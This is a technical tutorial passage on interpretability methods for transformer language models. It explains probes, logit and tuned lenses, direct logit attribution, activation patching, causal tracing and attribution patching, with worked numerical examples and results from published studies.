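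A probe that passes these checks can still mislead. Barez and colleagues note that word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe trained on one may be detecting the other. Later layers may also never use the information the probe reads. In their work on multimodal training, Zhang and colleagues found a probe that scored 100% at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that processes text and images, although their intervention had its largest effect at layer 5. When they limited the probe to the single direction used in the intervention, it was informative from layer 0 to layer 15, which narrowed the search but did not single out layer 5.

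A probe's accuracy can depend more on the token position it reads than on the layer. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) studied models that reason step by step while moving an agent through a grid. The probes predicted which of four moves the model would choose if it had to answer at a given point in its reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20. A linear probe scored 80.0% at layer 15 and 81.8% at layer 17, the best layer. Probing well-chosen positions instead of random ones improved accuracy by 12 to 16 percentage points at every layer.

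A full sweep would also test every position, but it needs labelled data and a probe for each combination of layer and position, which becomes a lot of work for a long chain of reasoning.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies the model's output step directly to the residual stream at layer n, leaving out everything the later layers add:

logit lens(xₙ) = softmax(norm(xₙ) W_U)

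Here norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020. It needs no labels or training, so one run of the model gives a reading at every layer and position.

For the John and Mary prompt, a researcher might plot the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" at the final position after each layer. If the curve rises sharply between two layers, something written there moved the stream in a direction that the output matrix maps to "Mary" over "John". The curve can also fall. The letter-counting study applied the lens before the attention and MLP blocks of each layer and tracked how far the right count lagged behind the answer the model gave. Together with patching, this pointed to the MLPs in the last two layers as the main components suppressing the right answer.

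The logit lens sometimes shows an intermediate word in the layers before the final answer. Zhang and colleagues' survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* describes a multilingual model whose middle layers gave readings close to English before the final layers switched to the target language. This is consistent with the model using English as an intermediate step, but the lens can't show that the model's output depends on that step.

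#### Why early readings mislead

The logit lens treats every layer as if it represented words the same way the last one does. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains that this works near the output but often fails in earlier layers, because the activations are not yet in the output matrix's coordinates.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, documented several such failures of the logit lens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. A researcher could mistake this for a prediction that the token will be repeated, but the residual stream may just still resemble that token's embedding. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*,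 found a similar artefact while tracing sign errors in mathematics. A Qwen model's token embedding favoured a minus sign before any layer had run.

The lens can also favour certain words regardless of the prompt. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many texts and compared that average with the model's average final output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. For comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by 0.0068 bits.

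One cause, which also applies to zero ablation, is that the missing layers' average contribution is not zero, and the output step may rely on it. Another is that the directions in which activations vary most change gradually from layer to layer.

The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix Aₙ and a learned vector bₙ for each layer:

tuned lens(xₙ) = logit lens(Aₙxₙ + bₙ)

The vector replaces the missing layers with their average contribution, much as mean ablation does, and the matrix converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. Training minimises the KL divergence between the tuned lens's prediction and the model's final output, so it needs text but no labels. Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens and was much less biased.

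The training target has a disadvantage for finding where the model computes something. If an early activation merely correlates with the eventual answer, the matrix can learn to convert that activation into the answer before the model has done so. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) relays the criticism that the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer on prompts with an unstated intermediate step. An early "Paris" from a tuned lens is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the model has already retrieved the city.

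#### The Jacobian lens

A method from 2026, the Jacobian lens, replaces the learned matrix with a measured one. Researchers calculate how a small change to the activation at layer n would change the final layer, and average the resulting matrix of derivatives, J̄ₙ, over many texts and positions:

Jacobian lens(xₙ) = softmax(W_U J̄ₙ xₙ)

Dimofte and colleagues used the logit lens to find the well-chosen positions in the grid experiment. They added up the probabilities it gave to direction words such as "left" and "up", and picked the positions with the highest totals. The average was highest at layer 15, within the range where probes did best. Although the lens helped locate information about the move, it was poor at identifying the move itself. When they took the move it rated highest of the four as the prediction, accuracy was 26.6%, barely above chance, at a layer where a linear probe reached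 80.0%.

### Direct logit attribution

The lens reads the running total in the residual stream. Direct logit attribution divides the final total among the components that produced it. Applying the residual update rule to every layer in turn gives, at the last position:

x_final = embedding + Σ head outputs + Σ MLP outputs

Let u be the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John". Without normalisation, the logit difference would be x_final · u, and a component with output c would contribute c · u. The contributions would add up exactly because the dot product distributes over the sum.

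GPT-2 applies layer normalisation before the unembedding:

norm(x) = γ × (x − mean(x)) / σ(x) + β

Here σ(x) is the standard deviation of the entries of x, and γ and β are learned vectors. With σ fixed at its value from the actual run, this operation is linear apart from a constant, as Ferrando and colleagues explain. Each component then contributes

contribution(c) = [γ × (c − mean(c)) / σ] · u

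and β adds a constant that belongs to no component. Llama and many other recent models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries and does not subtract the mean.

#### A worked example

A toy model has one layer, two heads, one MLP and a stream of two numbers. It uses RMSNorm with γ set to 1. The unembedding vector is (1, 0) for "Mary" and (0, 1) for "John", so u is (1, −1). The final stream is (7, 1), whose root mean square is √((49 + 1) / 2) = 5.

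| Component | Output | Output · u | Contribution after dividing by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Head A | (6, 0) | 6 | 1.2 |
| Head B | (−1, 1) | −2 | −0.4 |
| MLP | (1, −1) | 2 | 0.4 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 6 | 1.2 |

The logits are 7/5 = 1.4 for "Mary" and 1/5 = 0.2 for "John", and their difference is the 1.2 in the bottom row. Head A accounts for all of it, while the contributions of head B and the MLP cancel.

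The contributions describe this run and do not necessarily predict what happens if a component is removed. If a researcher sets head B's output to zero and the MLP's output stays the same, the stream becomes (8, 0), the divisor rises to 5.66, and the logit difference is 1.41. Subtracting head B's contribution of −0.4 from the original logit difference would instead give 1.6.

#### Effects through later components

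A larger error arises when one component depends on another. Suppose the MLP produces (1, −1) only when it detects what head A has written. Without head A, the MLP adds nothing, the stream is (0, 2) and the logit difference is −1.41. Removing head A therefore lowers the logit difference by 2.61, more than twice the head's direct contribution of 1.2. The table attributes the rest of the head's effect to the MLP or omits it because the divisor is held fixed.

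Ferrando and colleagues show where the missing effect goes by writing out the logits of a one-layer model:

logits = Attention(x) W_U + MLP(x + Attention(x)) W_U + x W_U

Attention appears twice, once directly and once inside the MLP, and direct attribution counts only the direct term. In the John and Mary circuit, the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name do so by changing the name movers' attention. Direct attribution attributes the resulting preference for "Mary" to the name movers, so a plot of direct contributions can make the earlier heads look unimportant.

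Researchers can divide a component's direct effect further. An MLP's direct effect is a sum over its neurons, and each neuron contributes its activation times its output vector's effect on the answer. A head's direct effect is a sum over the positions it attends to. Dividing it by position can show whether a name mover's contribution towards "Mary" came from the position of "Mary" or from somewhere else, which an attention pattern alone can't show.

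### Two studies where reading and intervening disagree

#### Function vectors

A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task when added to the residual stream. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) made such vectors for 12 tasks, including naming capitals and forming plurals, in six versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Each vector was the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them. Nadaf expected the logit lens to miss the answer wherever steering failed.

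The lens counted as successful if the right token was among its top ten predictions more than 10% of the time at its best layer. Steering counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%. Both methods succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model, and both failed in one. Steering alone succeeded in ten, and the lens alone in three.

The clearest example was naming capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a vector at layer 4 produced up to 88% accuracy, while the lens reached 5.6% at best. But the lens readings came from runs without the vector, so they show what the model represented before steering. The scoring also differed, because a steered answer counted as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the lens was scored only on the next token. When Nadaf applied the lens to steered runs, it still found the capital in at most 7.8%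 of cases. The capital probably often came later than the next token, since the lens at the last layer gives the model's actual next-token output.

Reading the vectors themselves avoids this problem. Nadaf applied the output step to each vector and listed its 50 highest-scoring tokens. Even for vectors that steered with more than 90% accuracy, most of these tokens were meaningless fragments, and on average only 0.3% to 3.5% were correct outputs for the task. This makes sense, since a vector that has to work for every country can't contain the capital of any particular one. It more likely sets up a task that later layers carry out.

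Nadaf then tried stronger decoders. A restricted tuned lens, which could only rescale and shift each dimension, recovered the answer in one of 14 cases (this check used a longer list). An MLP probe recovered it in five of the original ten. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, the probe ranked the right answer in its top ten 91.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for its control and 8.1% for the logit lens.

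On another task, naming the colour of an object, the probe scored between 82% and 88%, but a control with shuffled labels scored 88% to 99%, because a list of ten common colours usually includes the right one. Without the control, Nadaf would have concluded that all six models represented the answer in a readable form.

#### Verb bias

*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) studied the choice between the sentence structures of "I gave her a book" and "I gave a book to her". Verbs differ in how strongly they favour each structure, which is called verb bias. People and language models also tend to repeat the structure of a sentence they have just read.

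Zhou and colleagues built steering vectors by averaging activations at the verb after the model had read sentences that shared a verb and a structure. They then added these vectors to the model's activations on new sentences without that context. Their main results are for Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, and they intervened at about every fifth layer.

A probe identified which structure a vector came from with near-perfect accuracy from layer 5 onwards, even for verbs left out of its training. But vectors did not reliably make the model repeat that structure when they came from layer 10, as they did from layer 15 onwards.

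Zhou and colleagues also edited what they called the error signal, which measures how far the structure in the context departed from the verb's usual preference. Editing it had no visible effect at layer 10 but shifted the model's choices from layer 15 onward. Since the error signal combines the structure with the verb's bias, they suggest that the early layers represent both but have not yet combined them. Probes for the error signal support this, since their accuracy rose gradually and peaked between layers 17 and 23.

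For verb bias alone, the order was reversed. Editing it changed the output as early as layer 5, while probes tested on new verbs were weak up to about layer 7 and became accurate only around layer 10. The probe's test was harder, because it had to generalise to a new verb, whereas the edit used a direction fitted to all 22 verbs. Even so, a researcher using that probe to choose where to intervene would have started too late for verb bias and too early for structure.

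### What each scan can rule out

Negative results from probes and lenses rule out little, because the information may be at another position or in a form that the decoder can't read. A near-zero direct attribution does rule out a large direct contribution to the chosen logit difference in that run, but not an effect through later components.

| Scan | What a positive result rules out | What it leaves open |
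|---|---|---|
| Probe that beats its control on held-out data | That the activation carries no information related to the property | Whether the model uses it, and whether the probe reads the property itself or something correlated with it |
| Logit lens that ranks the answer highly | That the answer becomes readable only in later layers | Whether the reading comes from the input token or a general bias of the lens, and whether later layers use it |
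| Large direct logit attribution | That the component adds nothing directly to the answer's score | Which earlier components it depends on, and how the output would change without it |

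## Replacing activations layer by layer and reading the plot

Probes and lenses can suggest which layers matter, and activation patching can test them. The broadest sweep replaces the residual stream itself, one layer and one token position at a time:

```
clean = run(clean_prompt), saving the stream at every layer and position
LD_clean = logit_difference(clean)
LD_corrupted = logit_difference(run(corrupted_prompt))

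for each layer:
    for each position:
        patched = run(corrupted_prompt), with the stream at this layer
                  and position replaced by its saved clean value
        score[layer, position] = (logit_difference(patched) - LD_corrupted)
                                 / (LD_clean - LD_corrupted)
```

Researchers usually average the scores over many pairs of prompts and plot them as a heatmap. Suppose a four-layer model reads "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt and "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted one, and each landmark is a single token. An idealised heatmap, with invented numbers, might contain these scores:

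| Stream patched | "The" | Landmark | "is" | "in" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| After layer 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Some of these numbers would be the same in any model. The stream at "The" is identical in both runs, because attention heads can't read later positions, so patching it does nothing. Restoring the embedding of the only changed token turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one. After the last layer, the next-word prediction depends only on the final position. The informative numbers come from the layers in between, where most of the effect shifts from the landmark to "in" during layer 2.

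Patching every position at a layer would make the rest of the run match the clean run, so every layer would score 1. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) therefore patches the residual stream only at the last token before the model's choice.

*Activation Patching the Residual Stream*, a tutorial, runs the full sweep on Llama-3.3-70B. The question in the original prompt is which of Brad Pitt, Isaac Newton and Michael Jackson shares a profession with Albert Einstein, and the corrupted prompt replaces Einstein with Taylor Swift. With 80 layers and 28 tokens, the sweep takes 2,240 patched runs. Scores are high at "Einstein" in the early layers, at "Newton" and the comma after it in the middle layers, and at the last token from about layer 34.

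The tutorial suggests that the middle layers retrieve information about Newton, but a comparison or match at "Newton" is at least as plausible. Both prompts contain that word in the same place, so the residual stream there can differ between them only because attention has brought in something about Einstein or Swift. The plot's colour scale starts at zero, which hides negative scores as low as −0.25.

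### What a residual patch carries

At any position, the gap between the clean and corrupted streams after layer n is a sum:

clean stream − corrupted stream = Δ embedding + Σ Δ attention outputs + Σ Δ MLP outputs

Each Δ is a clean value minus the corresponding corrupted value, and the sums run over layers 0 to n. Patching the residual stream inserts the whole sum, while patching one MLP's output inserts a single term. After layer 15 the sum has 33 terms, so patching the residual stream can have a large effect at a layer where patching the attention or MLP output has almost none.

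A high score in a residual sweep therefore shows only that the information is present at that position and that later layers use it. If the score rises between two layers, the layer in between has brought the information to that position or computed it there. If the score falls, later layers depend less on that position.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, separated moving from computing in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They asked it questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and patched the stream from one question into another. Suppose the source is "two days after Monday" and the run that receives the patch has "three days after Thursday". The new answer then depends on what the patch carries:

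| What the patch carries | Answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses | Sunday |
| The number of days (two) | Saturday |
| The starting day (Monday) | Thursday |
| The result (Wednesday) | Wednesday |

At the last token, patches at layer 15 transferred the number of days 81% of the time, and patches from about layer 18 onward transferred the result. Patches at the starting day's token transferred the day, but only through layer 17. Feucht and colleagues concluded that the model copies first the number and then the day to the last token, and combines them there around layer 18. They could not transfer the day alone at the last token at any layer, because the number was already there when the day arrived.

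To narrow this down, they measured the stream after each attention and MLP block and patched only the directions that carried a given quantity. Both inputs were still separable just before the MLP in layer 18. The success rate for transferring the starting month in a matching task was about 80 percentage points lower just after that MLP, which suggests that it combines the inputs.

Information can remain in the stream at a token after the score there falls. In later layers, probes could still recover the day from its own token, but patching that token no longer changed the answer because the model had already copied the needed information elsewhere.

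### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* made this kind of plot well known in 2022. The researchers took 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and added noise to the embeddings of each prompt's subject, with ten noise samples per prompt. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. This noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from about 27% to 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

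They then restored the stream at one layer and position at a time. Two areas of the heatmap stood out. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which they expected because the model makes its prediction there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring the stream at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 points, nearly half the total effect.

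Next they restored attention and MLP outputs separately, ten adjacent layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for the MLPs and 1.6 for attention. At the last token of the prompt, attention had the larger effect, peaking around layer 32, where restoring it raised the probability of the answer to 16.5%.

A further test asked whether the stream at the last subject token needed the MLPs after it:

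1. Run the corrupted prompt and save every MLP output at the last subject token.
2. Run it again and restore the clean stream at that token after layer n.
3. Hold the later MLPs at that token to their saved, corrupted outputs.
4. Compare the effect with that of restoring the stream and leaving the MLPs free.

Step 3 would make little difference if the stream already contained everything the model needed from that token, and it did make little difference in the higher layers. In the lowest layers, restoring the stream no longer helped once the researchers held the MLPs fixed. Holding attention fixed instead did not produce this difference between low and high layers. The researchers proposed that middle-layer MLPs add facts about the subject at its last token and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. They tested this by editing one MLP to change a fact.

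The averages hide differences between prompts. For "Windows Media Player", the important token was "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" it was "Mitsubishi". When the researchers picked the best group of ten MLPs separately for each prompt, restoring it raised the probability to 23.6% on average, compared with 15.0% for the best fixed location. Part of this gap is expected, because picking the highest of many noisy measurements for each prompt inflates the average. Zhang and Nanda's comparison with matched prompts showed that the height of the peak also depends on the use of noise.

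### Restoring several adjacent layers at once

Causal tracing used ten-layer windows because restoring a single attention or MLP output generally had a negligible effect. The score plotted at layer 17 therefore measures the effect of restoring layers 13 to 22 together. If only layer 15 mattered, the plot would be high at every point from 10 to 19.

The same smearing affects the early layers of GPT-2. When Zhang and Nanda used five-layer windows, the first three points were high because all three windows included MLP 0, which strongly affects GPT-2's output on any task.

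Windows also make peaks taller. In the factual-recall experiment described earlier, Zhang and Nanda also compared two quantities:

window effect = effect of restoring the adjacent layers together

summed effect = sum of the effects of restoring each of those layers alone

If the layers contributed independently, the effect of patching a window of layers together would equal the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone. With the original noise and probability metric, the window's peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Window peaks were typically at least 20% higher than summed peaks across the metrics and corruptions tested. Patching one layer at a time gave only a weak peak at layer 15.

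They suggested two reasons. Restoring only MLP 15 may still leave MLP 16 adding corrupted information to the residual stream, while restoring a window that includes both prevents this. Or several layers may together perform a step that none can perform alone. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

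Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, show that patching several adjacent layers together can mislead about which layers matter. They studied LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. They hid the subject of each prompt and measured the share of the lost probability that each patch restored. Ten-layer windows gave peaks at layers 0 to 8 and 18 to 25, which could suggest that the model retrieves a fact and later decodes it. But when they tested layers one at a time, only attention in layer 0 had a sizeable effect, about 0.23. No single MLP in either range exceeded about 0.03.

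They concluded that the later peak was an accumulation of small, redundant contributions and not a second place of retrieval. The single-layer results can't establish this alone, since the early MLPs were just as weak individually. Guo and colleagues therefore also restored combinations of early components:

| Restored together | Share of the effect restored |
|---|---|
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
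| MLPs 1 to 8 | 0.781 |
| Attention in layer 0 and MLPs 1 to 8 | 0.943 |
| All of layers 0 to 8 | 0.936 |

Eight MLPs with effects of 0.03 each would add up to only 0.24, but together they restored 0.781, so a single-layer sweep would have missed most of this block's effect.

Using a window also assumes that layers which work together are adjacent. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) found in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* that the layers needed to recall a fact are often not adjacent.

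### Causal tracing on newer models

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four later models and again found an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs, and a late site, mainly in attention. The early peak was weaker in the diffusion models.

The division between MLPs and attention is less consistent. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing with 100 facts that each model recalled correctly. Effects were high in early MLPs in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, but highest in early attention layers in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model of the same size. The DeepSeek model is built on Qwen, so it offers little independent support for the difference. The 2022 study also found signs of an effect in early attention layers in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX.

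Choe and colleagues also got conflicting results from two tests. Restoring early attention in the Qwen-based models had a large effect, but severing it after restoring the stream made little difference. They suspected that severing hadn't suppressed attention enough, so they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, and the result again favoured attention. But zeroing five layers can disrupt a model for other reasons, so the conflict is still a reason for caution.

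In a mixture-of-experts model, even a single layer is a broad location, because each layer contains many MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) used a layer sweep on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base to select layer 44, then traced part of the effect to one expert in that layer.

### Reading the shape of a plot

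The same shape can mean different things in a plot of the residual stream and in a plot of single-layer outputs. The most common shapes support these readings:

| Shape | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Peak in the outputs of single layers | Those layers add something useful that the corrupted run lacks | Whether they produce it or pass on earlier work |
| Rise and fall in the stream at one position | Later layers read the information from that position during that range | Whether it is still present after the fall |
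| Step in the stream at the last position | The deciding information has arrived or formed there | Which component is responsible, and whether the answer is complete |
| Plateau in the stream | Patching has the same effect across those layers | Whether the content stays the same |
| Two sites at different positions | The model may pass information from one to the other | Whether they are connected or work separately |

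Plots for the John and Mary task show several of these shapes. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) swept the 12 layers of GPT-2 small and 15 token positions, using 30 pairs of prompts. Patches at the correct name helped throughout the network. Patches at the repeated name had a strong negative effect in early layers that faded by the middle layers. The final position became important by layers 10 and 11, which fits a circuit that moves information about the names to that position.

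#### Plateaus that contain more than one stage

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma et al., 2026) found two plateaus in Qwen3-VL-8B, a 36-layer vision-language model. Each image was a row of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and the prompt named a shape and asked for its letter. The source and target runs used different images and questions, so patching in a panel's location would give a different answer from patching in a letter.

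They patched the stream at the colon where the model was about to answer:

| Layers | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 | No change in at least 99.6% of cases |
| 23 to 29 | The model gives the letter from its own image, but at the panel selected in the source run |
| 30 onwards | The model gives the source run's letter in at least 95% of cases |

In the middle band, the stream therefore carries a pointer to a panel, and the model has not yet read the letter. If both runs had used the same image, the pointer and the letter would have led to the same answer, so the plot would have had one plateau from layer 23 without showing the change at layer 30.

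When Gandikota and colleagues patched every text token, the pointer also appeared, more weakly, at the word for the shape in layers 16 to 20. To test whether the two sites were connected, they let 16 attention heads at the colon read that word from a run containing the source's pointer and left everything else unchanged. The model then answered from the source's panel in 89.0% of cases.

Feucht and colleagues found another intermediate stage within a plateau. At layer 18, the model had computed the sum for "six months after August" but had not yet converted it to February. Patches from that layer onwards still transferred the answer from one calendar question to another. But when the researchers patched into an ordinary addition prompt instead, the model tended to output 14, the sum of six and August's place in the year, and never a month.

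#### Bands instead of single layers

Thavarasa and Sukumar used the swapped-rule prompts described earlier to separate the truth of a condition from the word it calls for. In Gemma-3-4B, patching at the number in the question had its largest effect in layers 14 and 15 and no effect by layer 20. At the last token, layers 20 to 22 carried the condition. So the model had evaluated the number, or at least used it, before the result affected the last token.

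They ran the same sweep on three models and in six languages:

| Model | Layers | Patches at the last token follow the condition most strongly at | Patches reliably follow the word from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 21 or 22 | 23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 27 | 29 to 35, depending on the language |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 23 | 30 |

The change is abrupt in the smallest model but gradual in the other two. In Qwen3-8B, patches followed the condition less and less consistently between layers 23 and 30, and then reliably followed the word.

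An ordinary pair of prompts, which differ only in the number, could not detect this transition. In Qwen3-8B, patches from such a pair changed the answer at least 95% of the time from layer 23 onwards. Thavarasa and Sukumar had decided in advance to pick the layer where this curve was highest. When the curve is this flat, its height can be reliable even though one or two prompts could determine which layer is highest. For Tamil, the rule selected layer 25, where the result narrowly failed their test for isolating the condition, although it passed at layer 23.

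### The depth at which inputs give way to outputs

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, tried to locate a similar change in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used calendar and clock problems, such as finding which month comes a given number of months after another.

They compared two ways of shifting an answer. An input-based intervention changed the activation at the starting month or the number, for example by adding the average activation for February minus the average for January. An output-based intervention changed the activation at the last token by adding the average activation over prompts where the model predicted one month, minus the average over prompts where it predicted another. For both, they measured how far the logit difference moved towards the new answer.

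Input-based interventions worked best in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and output-based interventions in the last third. Haim and McNamee defined the change point as the intermediate layer where the curves for the number and the output were closest. When they instead defined it by where smoothed curves crossed, the change points for the three tasks agreed to within 2.5% of a model's depth.

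They interpret this as a change from processing the context to forming a prediction. But the two interventions also act at different token positions. Once attention has copied the month and the number to the last token, changing them at their original positions will have little effect, whatever form the information takes at the last token. So the crossover may mark when information moves as much as when the model forms its answer.

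Studies that patch only the last token avoid this problem. In Thavarasa and Sukumar's three models and in Qwen3-VL-8B, such patches began to transfer the finished answer 60% to 83% of the way through the layers. The models and tasks differ too much to attribute this range to either alone, so two-thirds is only a rough guide to where this transfer will begin in another model.

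## Scoring every head, MLP and neuron at an affordable cost

A residual-stream sweep can narrow the search to a few layers and positions. To find which components are responsible, researchers patch the output of one component at a time. They usually show the results for attention heads as a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each head.

On the John and Mary task, only seven of the 144 cells for GPT-2 small passed Zhang and Nanda's cutoff when they used a matched prompt and the logit difference. The rows follow the order of computation, but heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so neighbouring cells in a row have no special connection. MLPs need only one column. There are too many neurons for a readable grid, so researchers usually rank them and look at the top of the list.

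Because exact patching takes a separate run for each component, it is manageable for heads, even in fairly large models, but not for neurons:

| Model | Layers | Attention heads | Neurons | Neuron patches on a 100-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 144 | 36,864 | 3.7 million |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 208 | 239,616 | 24 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1,024 | 458,752 | 46 million |
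| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 672 | 602,112 | 60 million |

*AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, where a node is one neuron at one token position. Patching them all for a single pair of prompts would take a month at 1,000 runs a second.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch from two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda proposed it in *Attribution Patching* as a fast way to find components worth patching exactly. Researchers had already used similar formulas to decide which parts of a network to prune.

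Let M(a) be the logit difference in the corrupted run, written as a function of one component's activation a. Exact patching measures

exact effect = M(a clean) − M(a corrupted)

If the two activations are close together, M is nearly a straight line between them. The first-order Taylor approximation is then

M(a clean) ≈ M(a corrupted) + ∇M · (a clean − a corrupted)

and subtracting M(a corrupted) from both sides gives

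estimated effect = ∇M · (a clean − a corrupted)

The gradient ∇M has one entry for each number in the activation. Each entry measures how fast the logit difference changes as that number changes, including the effects through later layers, which direct logit attribution leaves out.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save all the activations.
2. Run one backward pass from the corrupted run's logit difference, which yields the gradient for every activation at once.
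3. For each component, multiply the change in activation by the gradient, entry by entry, and add up the products.

Suppose a head outputs (1, 2) on the corrupted prompt and (3, 1) on the clean one, and the gradient in the corrupted run is (0.5, −0.2). Patching in the clean output changes the activation by (2, −1), so the estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 + (−0.2) × (−1) = 1.2. For a noising sweep, researchers take the gradient in the clean run and subtract the clean activation from the corrupted one.

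Nanda estimated how much compute attribution patching saves for GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. Patching each of the model's 1,200 heads at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass uses about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, or 30,000 times less compute. Nanda calls this comparison somewhat unfair, because a researcher could first patch each head at all positions together and then patch only the important heads at each position separately.

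An MLP's estimated score is also the sum of its neurons' scores, and an attention layer's is the sum of its heads' scores. Scores from different layers can't be added this way, because a later head's activation depends partly on earlier heads.

#### Where the straight line fits

Nanda compared the estimates with exact patching on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for head outputs, for the queries, keys, values and attention patterns inside heads, and for the outputs of most layers, but poorly for the residual stream and the first MLP.

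Normalisation explains part of the failure for the residual stream. It cancels any change that only makes the stream longer or shorter, so the gradient along that direction is zero. A small patch usually points in some other direction. Replacing the whole stream can change it a great deal along its own direction as well as others, and the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to such a large change. Nanda also suggests that the first MLP in GPT-2 small acts as an extension of the token embeddings. Moving from one token's embedding to another's is a jump between separate values, so a straight line is a poor model of what happens in between.

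Kramár and colleagues likewise recommend gradient methods for heads and neurons, and ordinary patching for whole layers or windows of layers. This division is convenient because a model has few layers to patch but a great many neurons.

### Saturated attention

Attribution patching can badly underestimate a change in where a head attends. The softmax turns the head's scores for the available positions into attention weights. If only one score changes, the weight on that position follows a sigmoid curve:

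σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here x is the score for that position relative to the combined scores of the others. The curve is steep near x = 0 and almost flat where the weight is close to 0 or 1.

Suppose x is 6 in the clean run, so the head puts 99.8% of its attention on "Mary". A corrupted query lowers x by 8, to −2, and the weight falls to 11.9%. The true drop is

σ(6) − σ(−2) = 0.998 − 0.119 ≈ 0.88

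The slope of the curve at x = 6 is σ(6) × (1 − σ(6)), or about 0.0025, so the gradient-based estimate of the drop is only 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. The patch nearly stops the head from attending to "Mary", but its estimated effect is about 1/45 of the true one.

The estimate depends on which end of the curve the gradient is taken from. At x = −2 the slope is 0.105, so the estimated change for the same step in reverse is 0.84. Estimates for noising and denoising can therefore differ by more than a factor of 40 even when the exact change in attention is the same.

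Kramár and colleagues found errors of this kind in Pythia-12B. They used a prompt whose answer is Barcelona's country and took the corrupted activations from a matching prompt about Beijing. Many queries and keys had large true effects but ranked low by estimated effect, and patching them often changed the attention weights a lot.

Underestimates are more damaging than overestimates in a first scan. If a researcher then uses exact patching to check only the top of the list, they will miss any important component that ranked too low, whereas an unimportant one that ranked too high just adds one run.

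### Effects that cancel

A component can affect the output directly and through later components, and the two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose patching a neuron adds 1.00 to the logit difference directly but takes away 0.90 through a later layer. Its total effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by a tenth, the calculation becomes

1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01

A 10% error in one part has made the total ten times too small.

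### How AtP\* repairs both failures

AtP\* is the modified version of attribution patching that Kramár and colleagues developed. It makes two changes to the estimates.

For queries and keys, it calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after the softmax. In the example above, it would multiply the full drop of 0.88 by the gradient with respect to the attention weight. Doing this for every query and key in the model takes less compute than two forward passes.

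To deal with cancellation, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. Kramár and colleagues call this GradDrop. It then averages the sizes of the resulting estimates, ignoring their signs:

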